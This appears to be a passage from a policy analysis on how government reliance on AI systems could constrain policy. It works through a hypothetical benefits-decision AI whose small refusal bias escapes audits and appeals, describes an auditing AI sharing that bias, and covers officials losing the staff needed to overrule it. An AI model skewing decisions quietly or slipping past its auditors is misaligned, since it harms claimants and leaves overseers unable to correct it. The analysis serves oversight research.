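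Suppose an AI system decides a million benefit claims a year. The rules clearly settle 900,000, and the other 100,000 depend on judgement. If the government's policy implies refusing half of the doubtful claims and the system refuses 52%, it turns down an extra 2,000 people a year. Each refusal looks reasonable on its own. If 5% of those refused appeal, appeals in doubtful cases increase from 2,500 to 2,600, which few people would notice. An equal bias in favour of claimants would be even harder to see, because people who receive money they weren't due don't appeal.

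Human officials also have leanings, and can delay policies they dislike, but their leanings partly cancel out. If 1,000 officials have independent leanings that are typically 10 percentage points in either direction, their average will typically be off by only about 0.3 points (10 ÷ √1,000). A single AI system with a 10-point lean applies the full 10 points to every case. Officials often have similar training and outlooks, so the real difference is smaller than this, though probably still large.

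The case for a narrow constraint starts with the 900,000 claims that the rules settle, because errors in these would soon produce complaints. Legislators who distrusted the system's judgement could also write more detailed rules, which would leave it fewer doubtful claims. Auditors can test whether its decisions on doubtful claims are biased. If they know that half of these claims deserve refusal, they need to review about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting a refusal rate of 52%, which is manageable for one large programme.

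Doing the same for 200 programmes would take nearly a million reviews. Auditors would therefore probably choose a few programmes to check, much as bond investors choose a few indicators, and would know little about the rest. They could use AI to review cases more cheaply, but an auditing system with the same bias as the system it audits will miss the problem. Appeals correct individual mistakes but reveal a pattern only if someone collects and compares the results.

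Auditors also need to understand the system. Mondaq reports Lin's finding that the Defense Department's assessment of Anthropic rested on a "core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". One mistaken assessment, made during a bitter dispute, doesn't show that governments in general can't oversee AI, but the department is better placed than most to understand a supplier's technology.

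An AI system could be involved in every government decision and still constrain few or none of them. If it carries out policy faithfully, it doesn't constrain the government at all, and may let ministers achieve things that a slow or unwilling civil service would have blocked. Davidson makes this point about aligned AI. If the system refused two kinds of task and followed instructions in everything else, its constraint would be narrow. The number of decisions it handles limits how broad the constraint can be, but the actual breadth depends on how the system was trained and who can change the system.

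Whether a government can overrule an AI system and keep operating depends on whether it still has people who can do the work. A ministry with 10,000 caseworkers can overrule the system in a tenth of cases at some expense. If it has kept only 500, it may be able to overrule the system in a few politically important cases and have to accept its other decisions. Spare staff would look like waste in any year when the system works well, so finance ministers will be tempted to cut them. Jedlička would expect public opposition to slow this down, and it may do so where people notice the decisions, but a bias of two percentage points in doubtful cases would be hard to notice.

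There is little direct evidence on this. The arithmetic shows that a broad influence could go undetected, but it does not show that any AI system now exerts one.

### How to tell narrow from broad

Counting the policies that change after a government becomes dependent on AI is a poor way to measure how broadly that dependence constrains it, because governments will change many policies for ordinary reasons, such as higher unemployment. Researchers would need to look for changes that the AI supplier, the AI system or investors favour and the government does not.

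| Dependence | Would suggest a narrow constraint | Would suggest a broad constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who use AI | Safe governments' yields react only to news that changes forecasts of inflation or borrowing | Yields also move in a consistent direction after labour or tax laws that leave those forecasts unchanged |
| AI suppliers | The list of prohibited uses stays short when a government has few alternatives | The list lengthens as alternatives disappear, or covers policies unrelated to AI |
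| Tax revenue from AI companies | Governments that rely on it more give way only on rules for those companies | They also give way on welfare, labour law or policing |
| AI in administration | Errors are concentrated in a few subjects, and officials often reverse them | Decisions in unrelated programmes lean the same way, and officials rarely overrule them |

The evidence on investors would be the easiest to collect, because bond prices are public and researchers already have a method. They could repeat the test of 47 reforms with laws passed since investors began using language models, and compare the results with those for 2004–2012. They would have to decide in advance which reforms the models are likely to rate as good for bonds, for instance by prompting the models.

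When a government agency changes its AI supplier, researchers can run something close to an event study. If the agency's rules and applicants stay the same, any jump in its refusal rate that month comes from the new model rather than policy. A jump in one programme would suggest that the model's influence is narrow, while jumps in dozens of unrelated programmes would suggest that it is broad. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is such a change, but the Pentagon is unlikely to publish the decisions researchers would need to compare.
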